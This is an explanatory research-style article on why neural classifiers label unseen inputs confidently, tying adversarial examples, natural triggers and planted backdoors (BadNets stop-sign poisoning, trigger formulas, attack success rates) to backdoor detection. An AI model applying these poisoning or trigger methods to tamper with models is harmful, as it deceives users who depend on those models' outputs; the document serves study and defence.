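# Why neural networks give unseen inputs a trained label, and what this means for detecting backdoors and poisoning

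## Unseen inputs, adversarial examples and backdoor triggers: the basic concepts

A neural-network classifier assigns each input one label from a fixed list. Its developers train it on labeled examples, such as photographs of traffic signs marked "stop" or "speed limit", and adjust the network until its outputs match those labels. After training, the network returns one of the labels for any image in the right format, even a photograph of a cat.

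People who work on reliability study this because a deployed system will eventually receive inputs its developers didn't anticipate, and security researchers study it because attackers can exploit it. Some attackers also tamper with training so that the model misbehaves whenever a secret pattern appears in its input. This hidden behaviour is called a backdoor, and many researchers work on detecting it. Detection is difficult because a model nobody tampered with can also misbehave on strange inputs, sometimes in ways that look a lot like a backdoor.

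### From an image to a single label

The network first turns the pixels into a list of numbers, its features. The last layer combines the features into one raw score per label, called a logit. A formula named softmax then converts the logits into positive numbers that add up to 1, and the program outputs the label with the largest of them:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}, \qquad \text{label} = \arg\max_k \, p_k$$

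Here $z_k$ is the logit for label $k$, and the sum is over all labels. The largest $p_k$ is usually called the model's confidence.

Suppose a sign classifier with three labels is given the picture of the cat, and its logits (invented for this example) are 1 for "stop", 5 for "speed limit" and 2 for "warning". Softmax then gives "speed limit" a probability of about 94%. If every logit were ten points lower, at −9, −5 and −8, the probability would still be 94%, because softmax depends only on the differences between logits. A picture that scores very low on every label can therefore get the same confident output as a picture that scores high on one. The probabilities of the three labels always add up to 100%, which leaves none for the possibility that the picture isn't a sign.

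This design assumes that the classes in the training data are the only ones that exist, which *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Valdenegro-Toro, 2026) calls the closed set assumption. *Towards Open Set Deep Networks* (Bendale and Boult, 2015) shows the effect of this assumption in a network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The network labelled a picture of rocks "baseball" and a fish of an unknown kind "hammerhead shark".

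The confidence can be high because training rewards a network only for telling its own classes apart. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a cat-and-dog classifier that is shown an image of an aeroplane. If the aeroplane has some feature that distinguishes cats from dogs, the classifier may label it with confidence, however little it resembles either animal.

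### Building in a "none of these" output

Developers can add a way to reject inputs. The simplest is to discard any input for which the network's confidence falls below a threshold. But Bendale and Boult found that only a small fraction of unknown inputs get low probabilities for every class. Li and colleagues tested 14 ImageNet models with thresholds set to accept 95% of familiar images. On average, the models also accepted more than 60% of unfamiliar images.

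Another option is to add a label for everything else. *Large-Scale Evaluation of Open-Set Image Classification Techniques* (2024) points out that a high probability for "unknown" lowers the probabilities of the known classes, because they must all sum to 1. But the extra label needs training examples, and nobody can collect examples of everything. Li and colleagues trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as the "unseen" class. It recognised bottles and cans as unseen, since they resemble cups, but did badly on hamsters and mice.

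Object detectors, which locate things within a larger scene, commonly have a label of this kind for background, according to *A Survey on Open Set Recognition* (2021). But *FindMeIfYouCan* (2025) notes that a detector may still report an unknown object as one of the known classes, with confidence above the threshold.

Other designs drop or modify softmax. *Teacher-Explorer-Student Learning* (2021) uses a separate yes-or-no output for each class, so all of them can be "no". Bendale and Boult's method, OpenMax, compares an input's logits with the average logits for the class in question, and moves probability to "unknown" when the two are far apart. It rejects many odd images, though Bendale and Boult conceded that a hammerhead altered to pass for a great white shark would still be accepted, because the two classes have such similar logits. The lack of a "none of these" output is therefore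 a design choice that developers can partly reverse, but every remedy so far still gives some unfamiliar inputs a trained label.

### Unfamiliar inputs and adversarial examples

An out-of-distribution input is of a kind that the training data never or almost never contained. Examples are the cat for a sign classifier and a dog of an unfamiliar breed for a classifier trained on only a few breeds. "Near" cases like the dog are usually harder to detect than "far" cases like the cat.

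Networks label some unfamiliar inputs with low confidence. Valdenegro-Toro trained a network on handwritten digits, showed it pictures of clothing and measured how uncertain its outputs were. A randomly chosen garment had a higher uncertainty than a randomly chosen digit 97% of the time (a separation score of 0.97), but the network labelled a few garments as digits with almost no uncertainty. Telling digits from clothing is close to the easiest version of this task, and the figures from Li and colleagues show that separation can be much worse with ordinary photographs.

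Sitawarin, Bhagoji and colleagues (2018) found similar behaviour in a traffic-sign classifier in *Rogue Signs*. They trained it on 43 kinds of German sign, then fed it company logos, each in 100 versions with random changes of angle, brightness and size. The classifier mostly gave the logos low confidence, and the label varied from version to version. It labelled one logo "bicycles crossing" with a confidence of 0.59, and the system rejected it as a false detection. After the researchers altered that logo by optimisation, the classifier labelled it "stop" with a confidence of 1.0.

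The altered logo is an adversarial example: an input that someone has changed by optimisation so that a trained model misclassifies it. The label the attacker wants is the target label. In its basic form the attack looks for an altered image $\tilde{x}$ that minimises

$$d(\tilde{x}, x) + \lambda \, \ell(\tilde{x}, T)$$

where $d$ measures how far the altered image has strayed from the original $x$, and the loss $\ell$ is small when the model outputs the target label $T$. The constant $\lambda$ sets the trade-off between the two. An attacker with access to the model's weights can compute which small change to each pixel lowers the total, make it, and repeat.

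To make their signs survive printing and filming, Sitawarin and colleagues averaged the objective over many random views. In a drive-by test, the system gave the target label to 56.6% of the detected frames of the printed logo and 95.2% of those of a sign built from a blank disc. The logo's result is well below the paper's advertised "over 95%". The full version of that work, *DARTS* (Sitawarin, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2018), attributes the security risk to the fact that the classifier gives an outcome for any input image.

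Each of these alterations is made for a single image. A universal perturbation is one fixed alteration that causes misclassification on most inputs. *Universal adversarial perturbations* (Moosavi-Dezfooli et al., 2016) showed that such alterations exist and can be nearly invisible. According to the survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018), perturbations limited to 4% of the size of the image (measured by a standard norm) fooled leading classifiers on roughly 80% of images or more. That figure counts any change of label, which is a weaker requirement than giving all those images one chosen label.

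### Poisoning, backdoors and the stop sign

Everything so far concerns honestly trained models. Poisoning is tampering with training data to change what the trained model does, perhaps only to make it worse. A backdoor is behaviour that someone deliberately puts into a model and that appears only when a trigger is present. Poisoning is the wider category, and a backdoor is one possible result (Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues, 2024, *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*). Backdoors can also be planted without poisoned data. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2020), in *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models*, did this by altering the code that computes the training loss.

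The demonstration in *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) started much of this work. *BadNets* describes a user who pays an outside party to train a network, then checks its accuracy on private test images before accepting it, so a dishonest trainer has to supply a network that passes this check.

BadNets tested backdoors on a dataset of 8,612 images of American traffic signs, grouped into stop, speed-limit and warning signs. It added copies of some training images with a small picture pasted near the bottom of the sign, and relabelled the marked stop signs as speed-limit signs. After training, the networks classified 90.3% of stop signs marked with a yellow square as speed-limit signs, 94.2% of those marked with a bomb, and 93.7% of those marked with a flower. These percentages are attack success rates, the share of inputs with a trigger that receive the target label.

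Average accuracy on unmarked signs was 89.3%, 87.1% and 90.2%, against 90.0% for a network without a backdoor, so a user who looked only at the average would probably have accepted all three. A user who checked each class might have hesitated over the bomb version, which scored 76.3% on speed-limit signs, against 88.3% for the network without a backdoor. Gu and his co-authors then photographed a real stop sign with a yellow Post-it note stuck on it, and the network labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

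The network in the paper had a built-in "not a traffic sign" output, but this gave no protection because the attack changed a genuine sign's label to another legitimate one. In a variant of the attack that aimed only to make the network wrong, accuracy on signs with the yellow square fell to 1.3%. A network without the backdoor scored 82.0% on signs with the same square, down from 90.0% on unmarked signs. The square alone therefore caused some of the loss in accuracy, and the tampered training caused nearly all the rest.

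The simplest kind of trigger, a patch like the yellow square, has a compact description, which Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, write as

$$x' = (1 - m) \odot x + m \odot \delta$$

The mask $m$ marks which pixels to replace and how strongly, $\delta$ holds the replacement pixels, and $\odot$ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication. The same $m$ and $\delta$ apply to every image $x$.

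Other triggers are real objects in a scene, or features that already occur in some unaltered inputs, such as a certain combination of words in a sentence. A trigger can also be a whole category of out-of-distribution inputs. *Detecting Semantic Backdoors in a Mystery Shopping Scenario* (2026) describes an image classifier backdoored to label pictures of fruit and vegetables as "horse".

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov also formally describe the pixel-pattern case. A clean model and a backdoored one output the same correct label on an ordinary input. When the trigger is added, the backdoored model switches to the attacker's label, while the clean model's label stays the same. It is reasonable to expect the clean model's label not to change when the trigger is a yellow square, but training doesn't guarantee it. A planted trigger often lies entirely outside the clean training data. In a companion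 experiment on handwritten digits, Gu and colleagues put their trigger in a corner of the image that they had checked was always dark in the originals. The clean data therefore had no examples showing how to label an image with a bright pixel there.

### Three claims that are easy to run together

When a clean model puts a strange label on a strange input, any of three different things may be going on. It helps to state them apart:

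1. An unseen input receives one of the trained labels, often with high confidence.
2. Someone can steer an unseen input to a label of their choosing.
3. One fixed pattern steers most inputs to the same label.

The fact that a network must give a cat one of its trained labels does not imply that there are patterns that make it label every input a stop sign. Unfamiliar inputs could be spread over many labels at low confidence, as happened with the unaltered logos. An attacker who can get any given logo classified as a chosen label may also need to run a new optimisation for each logo, and the change that works on one may have no effect on the next.

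Only a fixed pattern that works across inputs looks like a backdoor. The pattern has to override whatever else the picture contains. In the Post-it photograph the stop sign is still there in full view, with all the evidence that normally produces the label "stop", and the small yellow square outweighs it. The pattern also has to do this again and again without adjustment, on images its author has never seen. A backdoor needs exactly these properties to be of any use to an attacker who plants it before knowing which inputs will come along. ("Most inputs" may mean most inputs of one class, as with the stop signs.)

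Backdoor-like behaviour does not prove that someone planted a backdoor. A pattern or transformation that acts like a backdoor trigger in a model nobody tampered with is a natural trigger. Tao and colleagues deliberately define natural and planted triggers by the same outward behaviour. A universal perturbation that sends most inputs to one label in a clean model also counts as a natural trigger.

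| | Did someone optimise the input? | Does one pattern work on many inputs? | Did someone tamper with training? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary unfamiliar input | No | There is no added pattern | No |
| Adversarial example | Yes, usually for each input separately | Only if it is a universal perturbation | No |
| Natural trigger | Usually once, to find the pattern | Yes | No |
| Planted trigger | Not necessarily; the attacker can simply pick a pattern | Yes | Yes |

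The two kinds of trigger differ in the model's history, which can't be seen in its outputs, and in whether anyone had to search for the pattern. Someone who has just found a pattern by searching can't use the second difference to tell which kind it is.

### What a detector can examine

A detector can look for a backdoor in the finished model, the training data or the live input. A defender checking the finished model has its weights, and perhaps a small set of clean examples, and tries to determine whether it contains a backdoor. A check of the training data looks for tampered samples that someone has added. A check of the live input runs while the model is in use and tries to catch inputs that carry a trigger.

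Which of these is possible depends mostly on what the defender has access to. TrojAI, a programme of the US intelligence research agency IARPA, focused on finished models. The programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall et al., 2026), explains that many organisations get their models from vendors or public repositories and never see the training data.

Some methods detect backdoors in trained models by looking for statistical anomalies in the weights, without running the model. The main alternative is trigger inversion, which uses optimisation to search for a pattern that makes the model give many inputs the same label. The detector treats a suspicious result as a sign of a backdoor.

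Such a search tests whether one fixed pattern works across inputs, and a natural trigger can pass that test just as a planted one can. A false positive is a clean model that a detector reports as tampered with, and a user would want to know how often these occur before rejecting a supplier's model. Pichler and colleagues observed in 2024 that almost all defences had been evaluated only on backdoored models, with no false positive rate for clean ones.

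## What theory says about a network's answer outside its training data

Whether a search for triggers finds anything in a clean model depends on how the model responds to inputs unlike its training data. Most theorems about this concern small or simplified networks, but one covers almost every network of a very common type and helps explain why classifiers can be so confident about meaningless inputs.

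### Why confidence rises far from the training data

A common type of neural network, the ReLU network, alternates layers of weighted sums with layers of rectified linear units (ReLUs), which leave positive numbers unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that such a network's confidence approaches 100% along almost any straight line leading away from the data.

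The proof starts with a single input. For that input, each unit either passes its number on or outputs zero. With this on-off pattern held fixed, only multiplication by constants and addition remain, so the logits are an affine function of the input (a weighted sum plus a constant):

$$f(x) = Vx + a$$

Row $v_k$ of the matrix $V$ holds the weights for label $k$. Inputs that share an on-off pattern form a region, and each region has its own $V$ and $a$. A network with $N$ units has at most $2^N$ patterns, so the number of regions is finite. Each region is convex, which means a straight line between any two of its points stays inside it.

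Now multiply every number in an input $x$ by a growing factor $\alpha$. The inputs $\alpha x$ form a ray that starts at the origin, the all-zero input. Because regions are convex, the ray can't leave a region and come back to it later. It has only finitely many regions to pass through, so it must eventually enter one and stay there. From then on, the logits are

$$f_k(\alpha x) = \alpha \, (v_k \cdot x) + a_k$$

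The gap between the score of the label with the largest $v_k \cdot x$ and each other score grows at a constant rate, so that label's softmax probability tends to 1. The argument also applies to networks with convolutions, pooling and skip connections, since these are all piecewise affine. It fails if two labels have identical weights in the last region, which Hein and colleagues consider hardly imaginable in a normally trained network.

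A network with one input $x$ and two labels might have the logits $2x+1$ and $-x$. At $x=1$ the logits are 3 and −1, so the first label has a probability of $1/(1+e^{-4})$, or 98.2%. At $x=10$ they are 21 and −10, and the probability is practically 100%. The network's confidence is higher at 10 than at 1 even if all its training data lay between −1 and 1.

A confidence threshold can't catch such inputs. Dividing all logits by a constant before softmax, a common way to make a model less confident, doesn't help either, because it shrinks the differences between logits but doesn't stop them from growing without limit along the ray.

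However, the theorem doesn't guarantee that any particular label can be reached this way. In the example, the second label wins for large negative $x$. Suppose a third label has a constant logit of 3. It wins only between −3 and 1, so it never wins far from the origin. The theorem therefore supports the claim that unseen inputs can receive a trained label with high confidence, but an attacker who wants one particular label may not find it far along any ray.

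Other kinds of classifier behave differently. In a radial basis function (RBF) network, each logit is a weighted sum of bumps centred on the training examples:

$$f_k(x) = \sum_l \alpha_{kl} \, e^{-\gamma \lVert x - x_l \rVert^2}$$

Far from every training example $x_l$, all the bumps are close to zero and so are all the logits, so softmax gives each label about the same probability. Hein and colleagues also proved what distance is enough to guarantee this. For example, with ten labels, $\gamma = 1$ and weights that differ between any two labels by at most 10 in total, every label has a probability between 9% and 11% once the input is about 2.2 units from the nearest training example.

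RBF networks are rare in practice because they generalise poorly. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy tried to train deeper versions that would resist adversarial examples (*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, 2014), but every network that resisted them had a high error on its training set.

### Bounded images and a training remedy

The rays in the theorem extend infinitely. If pixel values must stay between 0 and 1, a ray leaves the set of valid images before the theorem guarantees anything.

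Hein and colleagues tested images within the permitted range of pixel values. They multiplied images of random noise by a growing factor until the classifier reached 99.9% confidence, then cut the pixel values back to that range. The median factor was 1.5 for a classifier of handwritten digits and 8.1 for one trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. Across four datasets, 98.7% to 99.9% of the resulting images still got a confidence above 95%. This is a narrow test, though, because many of the images were mostly white. After the cut, a factor of 8.1 leaves about 88% of the values in a noise image at the maximum.

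They also proposed a remedy, in which half of each training batch consists of noise images and the loss penalises confidence on them. A stronger version, called ACET, searches near each noise image for the point where the network is most confident and penalises the confidence there. The table gives the average confidence of the CIFAR-10 classifiers. With ten labels, the lowest possible value is 10%.

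| Input | Ordinary training | Penalty on noise | Penalty on worst-case noise (ACET) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 test images | 94.9% | 94.6% | 94.8% |
| Random noise | 82.5% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| Noise optimised for high confidence | 100.0% | 98.5% | 11.2% |
| Photographs of house numbers | 80.0% | 32.7% | 26.3% |
| Photographs from CIFAR-100, a similar set with other classes | 76.4% | 76.1% | 76.4% |
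| Adversarial versions of test images | 100.0% | 100.0% | 63.3% |

ACET didn't harm accuracy, with a test error of 8.44% against 8.87% for ordinary training. It worked very well on noise but did nothing for the CIFAR-100 photographs, which a deployed classifier would be more likely to receive. A network trained with ACET is still a ReLU network, so the theorem still applies to it. The median factor needed for 99.9% confidence rose from 8.1 to 45.3 on CIFAR-10 and didn't change on CIFAR-100.

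*Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (Rashid, Hacker and colleagues, 2024) changes the architecture instead, adding a "none of these" label whose logit is a positively weighted sum of the squares of the network's features. Along a ray, the ordinary logits grow in proportion to $\alpha$ and the extra one in proportion to $\alpha^2$, so the extra logit is provably the largest far enough out. Rashid and colleagues also point out that the theorem doesn't apply to networks with layer normalisation, which rescales the features to a standard size, because their logits can't grow without limit. But these networks can still be very confident, since a gap of 10 between two logits already gives 99.995% confidence.

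### Many small changes add up

To explain how someone can choose the label, a different argument is needed. Goodfellow and colleagues traced adversarial examples to the fact that networks behave too much like linear functions. In a linear model the logit is $w \cdot x$, and adding a perturbation $\eta$ changes it by $w \cdot \eta$. If no input number may change by more than $\epsilon$, the most effective choice is to move each one by $\epsilon$ in the direction of the sign of its weight. The logit then rises by

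$$\epsilon \, m \, n$$

where $n$ is the number of inputs and $m$ the average size of a weight. With 3,072 inputs and an average weight of 0.05, changing each input by 0.01 raises the logit by about 1.5. With ten times as many inputs, the same change raises it by 15.

For deep networks, Goodfellow and colleagues took a single step of this kind, using the slope of the loss with respect to each pixel in place of the weight. On handwritten digits, a step of 0.25 made a maxout network (another piecewise linear design) misclassify 89.4% of images, with an average confidence of 97.6% on the mistakes.

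They also tested what label a CIFAR-10 network gives to pure noise, and whether a small change to the noise can produce a chosen label. The network gave 93.4% of random noise images a label with a probability above one half. It labelled 49.7% of these images as frogs and none as trucks or airplanes. Then they took one small step from each noise image towards a chosen label. For the two labels that had not appeared, this worked every time for trucks and 24.7% of the time for airplanes. The average over all ten labels was 75.3%.

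*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) challenged the linear explanation by testing the assumption that an image and its adversarial version lie in the same linear region. It found that they lie in different regions, and that the network was less linear in the adversarial direction than in a random one. These results rule out the strict version of the explanation, but a looser version could still hold, in which the slopes change from region to region but point roughly the same way, so that small changes to the input keep adding up.

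### Directions the training data never use

The formula $\epsilon m n$ takes the weights as given and doesn't explain why a trained model would have large weights in directions irrelevant to its task. One reason is that training never changes some of those weights.

Consider a linear classifier with logits $z_k = w_k \cdot x + b_k$. Gradient descent, the standard training method, repeatedly moves each weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. For one training example $x$, the slope of the usual loss with respect to $w_k$ is

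$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial w_k} = (p_k - y_k)\, x$$

where $y_k$ is 1 for the correct label and 0 for the others. If a pixel is zero in every training image, the slope for its weight is zero at every step, and the weight keeps the random value it had before training. The always-dark corner where Gu and colleagues put their trigger is a case of this.

The same is true of combinations of pixels. Suppose that every training picture, minus the average image, is a mixture of the same 50 patterns. Each training step adds some mixture of those patterns to $w_k$, so the part of $w_k$ perpendicular to all 50 never changes.

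With 3,072 inputs, as in a CIFAR-10 image, this leaves 3,022 unused directions. Let the initial weights be random, with mean 0 and variance 1/3,072. The untrained part of each label's weight vector then has a squared length of about 3,022/3,072, so its length is about 0.99. Moving the input a distance $s$ along the untrained part of the target label's weights raises the target logit by $0.99s$. If another label leads by 5, the required distance is about 5.04, and spread over all the inputs this comes to

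$$\frac{5.04}{\sqrt{3072}} \approx 0.09$$

per coordinate (as a root mean square). On a scale from 0 to 1, that adds a visible grain to the picture but leaves it easy to recognise. For larger images the shift is smaller. With 150,528 inputs, a common size, and data that still use only a tiny share of the directions, it would be about 0.013.

Each label's untrained weights are drawn independently, and independent random vectors in so many dimensions are almost perpendicular. The shift that raises one label's logit by 5 therefore typically changes any other by only about 0.1. Each label has its own direction, and an attacker can choose any of them. Random noise of the same size is nearly perpendicular to all of these directions, so it would barely change the ranking of the labels.

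In a linear model, a given shift adds the same amount to the target logit on every image. This shift gives the target label to every image where the highest logit exceeds the target logit by less than 5, and a larger shift does the same for the rest. Such a shift is a natural trigger, and this clean model has one for each label.

Two ordinary training choices weaken the effect. Starting with weights ten times smaller raises the required shift to 0.9 per coordinate, nearly the whole range of a pixel. Weight decay, which shrinks all weights slightly at each step, weakens the effect more gradually. Training on the data doesn't rebuild the unused part of the weights, so after $T$ steps with step size $\eta$ and decay strength $\lambda$, a fraction $(1-\eta\lambda)^T$ of it is left. With $\eta = 0.1$ and $\lambda = 0.0005$, 10,000 steps leave 61% and raise the required shift to 0.15. After 100,000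 steps, less than 1% is left and the required shift is far outside the range of a pixel.

Real images fit this description only approximately. In *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023) measured how many directions account for most of the variation in two datasets. In CIFAR-10, 98 of the 3,072 directions held 90% of the variance and 216 held 95%. For handwritten digits, 86 of the 784 directions held 90% and 153 held 95%. The remaining directions generally still vary a little, so the weights along them receive some training.

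### From linear models to two-layer networks

Melamed and colleagues proved a version of this argument for a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units. They assumed that the data lie exactly on a flat subspace, that there are only two labels, and that training changes only the first layer. The network's output is

$$N(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{m} u_i \max(0,\, w_i \cdot x)$$

and its sign gives the label. As in the linear model, the part of each $w_i$ perpendicular to the data keeps its initial value. Let $\ell$ be the number of unused directions out of $d$, and $k$ the number of hidden units that are active on a given input. With high probability, the slope of the output in the unused directions is at least

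$$\sqrt{\frac{k\,\ell}{2\,m\,d}}$$

With half the units active and nearly all directions unused, this is about 0.5.

A steep slope at one point doesn't guarantee that the label will change, because units can switch on or off along the way. Melamed and colleagues therefore constructed a specific perturbation. To lower the output, it moves the input along the untrained parts of all units with negative $u_i$ and against the untrained parts of all units with positive $u_i$. If the unused directions greatly outnumber the units, these untrained parts are nearly perpendicular to one another, so the move increases the input to every negative unit without increasing the input to any positive one. The direction is the same for every input on the data subspace, though the required distance varies. A network of this kind therefore has a universal perturbation towards each label.

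The theorem is informative only when the number of inputs is very large, because its assumptions are strict and its bound on the size of the perturbation is loose. The proof requires $\ell \ge 32(m-1)\log(m^2 d)$, which allows only about eight hidden units with the 3,022 unused directions of the earlier example. Melamed and colleagues describe this limit as a weakness of their proof technique. For an output of 5, with a quarter of the units active and of the helpful sign, the bound allows a shift of about 4 per coordinate, compared with 0.09 in the linear model.

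Their experiments went somewhat further, using three-layer networks trained on handwritten digits reduced to 32 directions, with first-layer initial weights of different sizes. Smaller initial weights made attacks in the unused directions harder, as the theory predicts, but made almost no difference to attacks within the 32 directions. Weight decay doesn't solve the whole problem either. The ordinarily trained networks in the table above all used it, at a strength of 0.0005, and were still fully confident on adversarial images.

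Adversarial examples often transfer from one network to another, which also suggests that untrained weights can't be the only cause. Goodfellow and colleagues made some with a maxout network and gave them to a simple softmax classifier. When both models were wrong, they chose the same wrong label 84.6% of the time. Two models with independently drawn initial weights have unrelated untrained parts, so a pattern computed from one should hardly affect the other. The agreement must come from something both models learned from the data.

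### How training can lead to fragile networks

Many different settings of the weights fit the same training data. The tendency of gradient descent to arrive at particular ones is its implicit bias. Earlier theorems by Lyu and Li and by Ji and Telgarsky describe this bias for a broad class of ReLU networks with two labels. Once such a network classifies all its training data correctly and training continues indefinitely, the direction of the weight vector $\theta$ approaches a candidate solution of

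$$\min_\theta \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert\theta\rVert^2 \quad \text{such that} \quad y_i\, N_\theta(x_i) \ge 1 \text{ for every } i$$

where $y_i$ is the correct label, 1 or −1. (A candidate solution satisfies the standard first-order conditions for an optimum but need not be one.) In other words, training tends towards small weights that still give every example a clear score. For a linear classifier, the smallest such weights also put the boundary between the labels as far as possible from the examples.

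*Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* (Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir, 2022) showed that these two goals can conflict in networks with one hidden layer. Its simplest example has $d$ training inputs, each with a single non-zero coordinate of size $\sqrt{d}$. Half are labelled 1 and half −1. A robust network can use one hidden unit per example, whose negative constant keeps it inactive on all the others. With $d = 3{,}072$, no perturbation shorter than about 27.7 changes a label.

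Without the negative constants, the network can fit the data with weights half as large. But each example then sits exactly at the threshold of every other unit, so a small step activates all the units of the opposite label at once. Each of these $d/2$ units lowers the output by only $4/d$, but together they lower it from 1 to −1. The step has length about 2.8 for any $d$.

Vardi and colleagues proved more generally that adversarial perturbations exist when the training inputs are nearly perpendicular to one another and both labels are reasonably common. The perturbation is a multiple of $\sum_i y_i x_i$, the sum of the examples with one label minus the sum of those with the other, so it lies entirely in directions that the data use. Apart from its sign, the same vector works for every training example and every network that this training might produce. This is consistent with the fact that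 adversarial examples transfer between networks.

The proof only covers datasets up to a certain size. With 3,072 inputs and exactly perpendicular examples, the limit is 1,024 examples. Vardi and colleagues went well past their theoretical limit in experiments on random data, using up to $d^{1.5}$ examples, where $d$ is the number of inputs. At least 92% of the examples still had nearly the minimum score, and one small perturbation changed the labels of all the examples in that group. Changing the number of hidden units from 100 to 8,000 made almost no difference.

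*The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (Frei, Vardi and colleagues, 2023) extends the result from training examples to new ones. It assumes that the data form $k$ clusters with nearly perpendicular centres and one label per cluster. In the limit of training, networks classify new examples correctly with high probability, but adding or subtracting one fixed vector, depending on the label, changes the classification of almost all of them. The vector's length is proportional to $\sqrt{d/k}$, where $d$ is the input dimension, so it is half as long with four times as many clusters. A network with one hidden unit per cluster can classify the same data robustly. *Feature Averaging* (2024) studies similar clustered data and attributes the fragility to gradient descent averaging the features of different clusters.

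These conditions are also hard to meet at realistic sizes. For a network with 3,072 inputs, the assumptions of Frei and colleagues allow at most nine clusters when the clusters are very tight and their centres are exactly perpendicular. If the clusters are as wide as the assumptions permit in principle, the assumptions can't be met at that size with any number of clusters.

*On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks* (Smorodinsky, Gimpelson and Safran, 2026) shows how slowly training can approach these limits, using a network with two hidden units and two training points, at −1 and 1. The most robust boundary is at 0. Gradient descent converges to it, but for almost all starting weights the remaining distance shrinks only in proportion to $1/\ln t$ after $t$ steps. The distance left after 1,000 steps therefore halves only after about a million steps, and halves again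 after about a trillion. Smorodinsky and colleagues prove this rate only for this case, but they think larger networks are very unlikely to converge faster.

Slow convergence also makes the negative theorems harder to apply, since they too describe networks in the limit of unlimited training. Vardi and colleagues approached that limit by repeatedly raising the step size until the loss was below $10^{-30}$, far lower than in ordinary practice.

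The direction of the bias also depends on the network's design and training objective. Smorodinsky and colleagues cite a proof by Min and Vidal that, on clustered data, a modified ReLU leads to robust networks. *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes* (2026) proves that when a linear classifier is trained on adversarial examples, gradient descent tends towards the solution with the largest robust margin. An earlier proof of this required extremely small steps. Fragility therefore results from particular combinations of data, architecture and training, and the theorems don't show that it is unavoidable.

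### The distance to deep networks

Most results for networks with many layers concern random weights, before any training. *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (2022) proves that a single gradient step produces adversarial examples in fully connected random networks. Daniely and Mehalel (2026), in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, extended this to convolutional networks, the usual design for images. They showed that, with at least 95% probability, one gradient step changes the label, and that the required distance is about $\lVert x \rVert / \sqrt{d}$, essentially the smallest possible. A 2025 proof needed a larger distance and gave no way to find the examples. The 2026 proof assumes a fixed number of layers, widths that don't increase too much from layer to layer, and smooth activation functions, which excludes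 ReLU.

Random networks matter here because training starts from one, but trained networks aren't random. A theorem that followed a deep network's weights through training would have to handle several complications at once. *How Does the ReLU Activation Affect the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent* (2026) finds that even with a hidden layer of one or two ReLU units, the solution depends on a subset of the training examples, and the data determine which subset. This doesn't happen in linear models.

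Real images also don't lie on a flat subspace. If an object moves across a picture, for example, the set of possible images curves through many directions, so a direction that is unused near one image may be in use near another. Melamed and colleagues list the curved case as an open problem. In that case, a fixed pattern that works on every image is harder to justify, because it would have to point away from the data near every image.

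The theorems on trained two-layer networks cover only two labels, so any perturbation that changes the label produces the target label. With ten labels, it may produce a label other than the target. Of the arguments above, only the one for linear models gives a separate direction for each of many labels.

They also allow the perturbation to cover the whole image, while the Post-it note in the stop-sign attack covers only a small part of it. In the linear example with 3,072 inputs, a patch of 5 by 5 pixels contains only 75 of them. To overcome a lead of 5 through untrained weights alone, the patch would need to change each input by about 3.7, but the full range of a pixel value is 1. A patch that changed each value by half the range, on average, would have to measure about 15 by 15 pixels in a 32 by 32 image. A small patch that determines a clean model's answer must therefore rely mostly on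 something the model has learned.

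## Experiments on which label unseen inputs receive

In some experiments on ordinary trained networks, researchers optimise an input until the network gives it a particular label. Such inputs can get almost any label with near certainty. In other experiments, researchers record the network's outputs for unfamiliar inputs without optimising them. These outputs tend to become less confident and more alike as the inputs get stranger.

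### Images optimised to receive a chosen label

In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) tried to make one image for each of a network's labels. They used an evolutionary algorithm, which needs only the network's outputs. It stores the highest-scoring image so far for each label. At each step it copies a stored image, changes the copy at random and runs the network on it. If the copy scores higher for any label than the image stored for that label, the copy replaces that image.

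The experiments used two kinds of image. In the first, each pixel varied independently, so the images looked something like television static. In the second, a formula computed each pixel's colour from its position, which produced stripes, symmetries and repeated shapes.

Both static and patterned images fooled a small network that classifies handwritten digits, for all ten labels. Within 50 generations, the algorithm produced static images that the network classified as each digit with at least 99.99% confidence, although they looked nothing like digits. AlexNet, a network trained on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, was harder to fool. After 20,000 generations, the median confidence for static images was 21.59%, and only 45 labels had an image that scored 99% or more. Patterned images reached a median of 88.11% after 5,000 generations. Nguyen and colleagues also used gradient ascent, which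 uses the network's weights to compute how to change each pixel, and again got mostly unrecognisable images with 99.99% confidence.

This is good evidence that someone can steer an unseen input to a label of their choosing. It also shows that a failed search is little evidence that no such input exists, since patterned images succeeded for many labels where static had failed. But Nguyen and colleagues used each image as a complete input and didn't add it to other pictures, so the experiment doesn't show that adding one pattern to many different images can change their labels.

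Many of the patterned images contained a recognisable feature of the target class. The "starfish" image had the orange of a starfish and the blue of water, and the "baseball" image had red stitching on white. A second network with the same design and training data but different initial weights often gave the images the same labels. For ImageNet, it agreed with the first network on 64.4% of the images, though both had at least 99% confidence on only 6.1%. AlexNet and GoogLeNet, which have different designs, agreed on 17% to 21%. With 1,000 labels, that is far above chance, so the labels must partly depend on features that both networks learned from the data.

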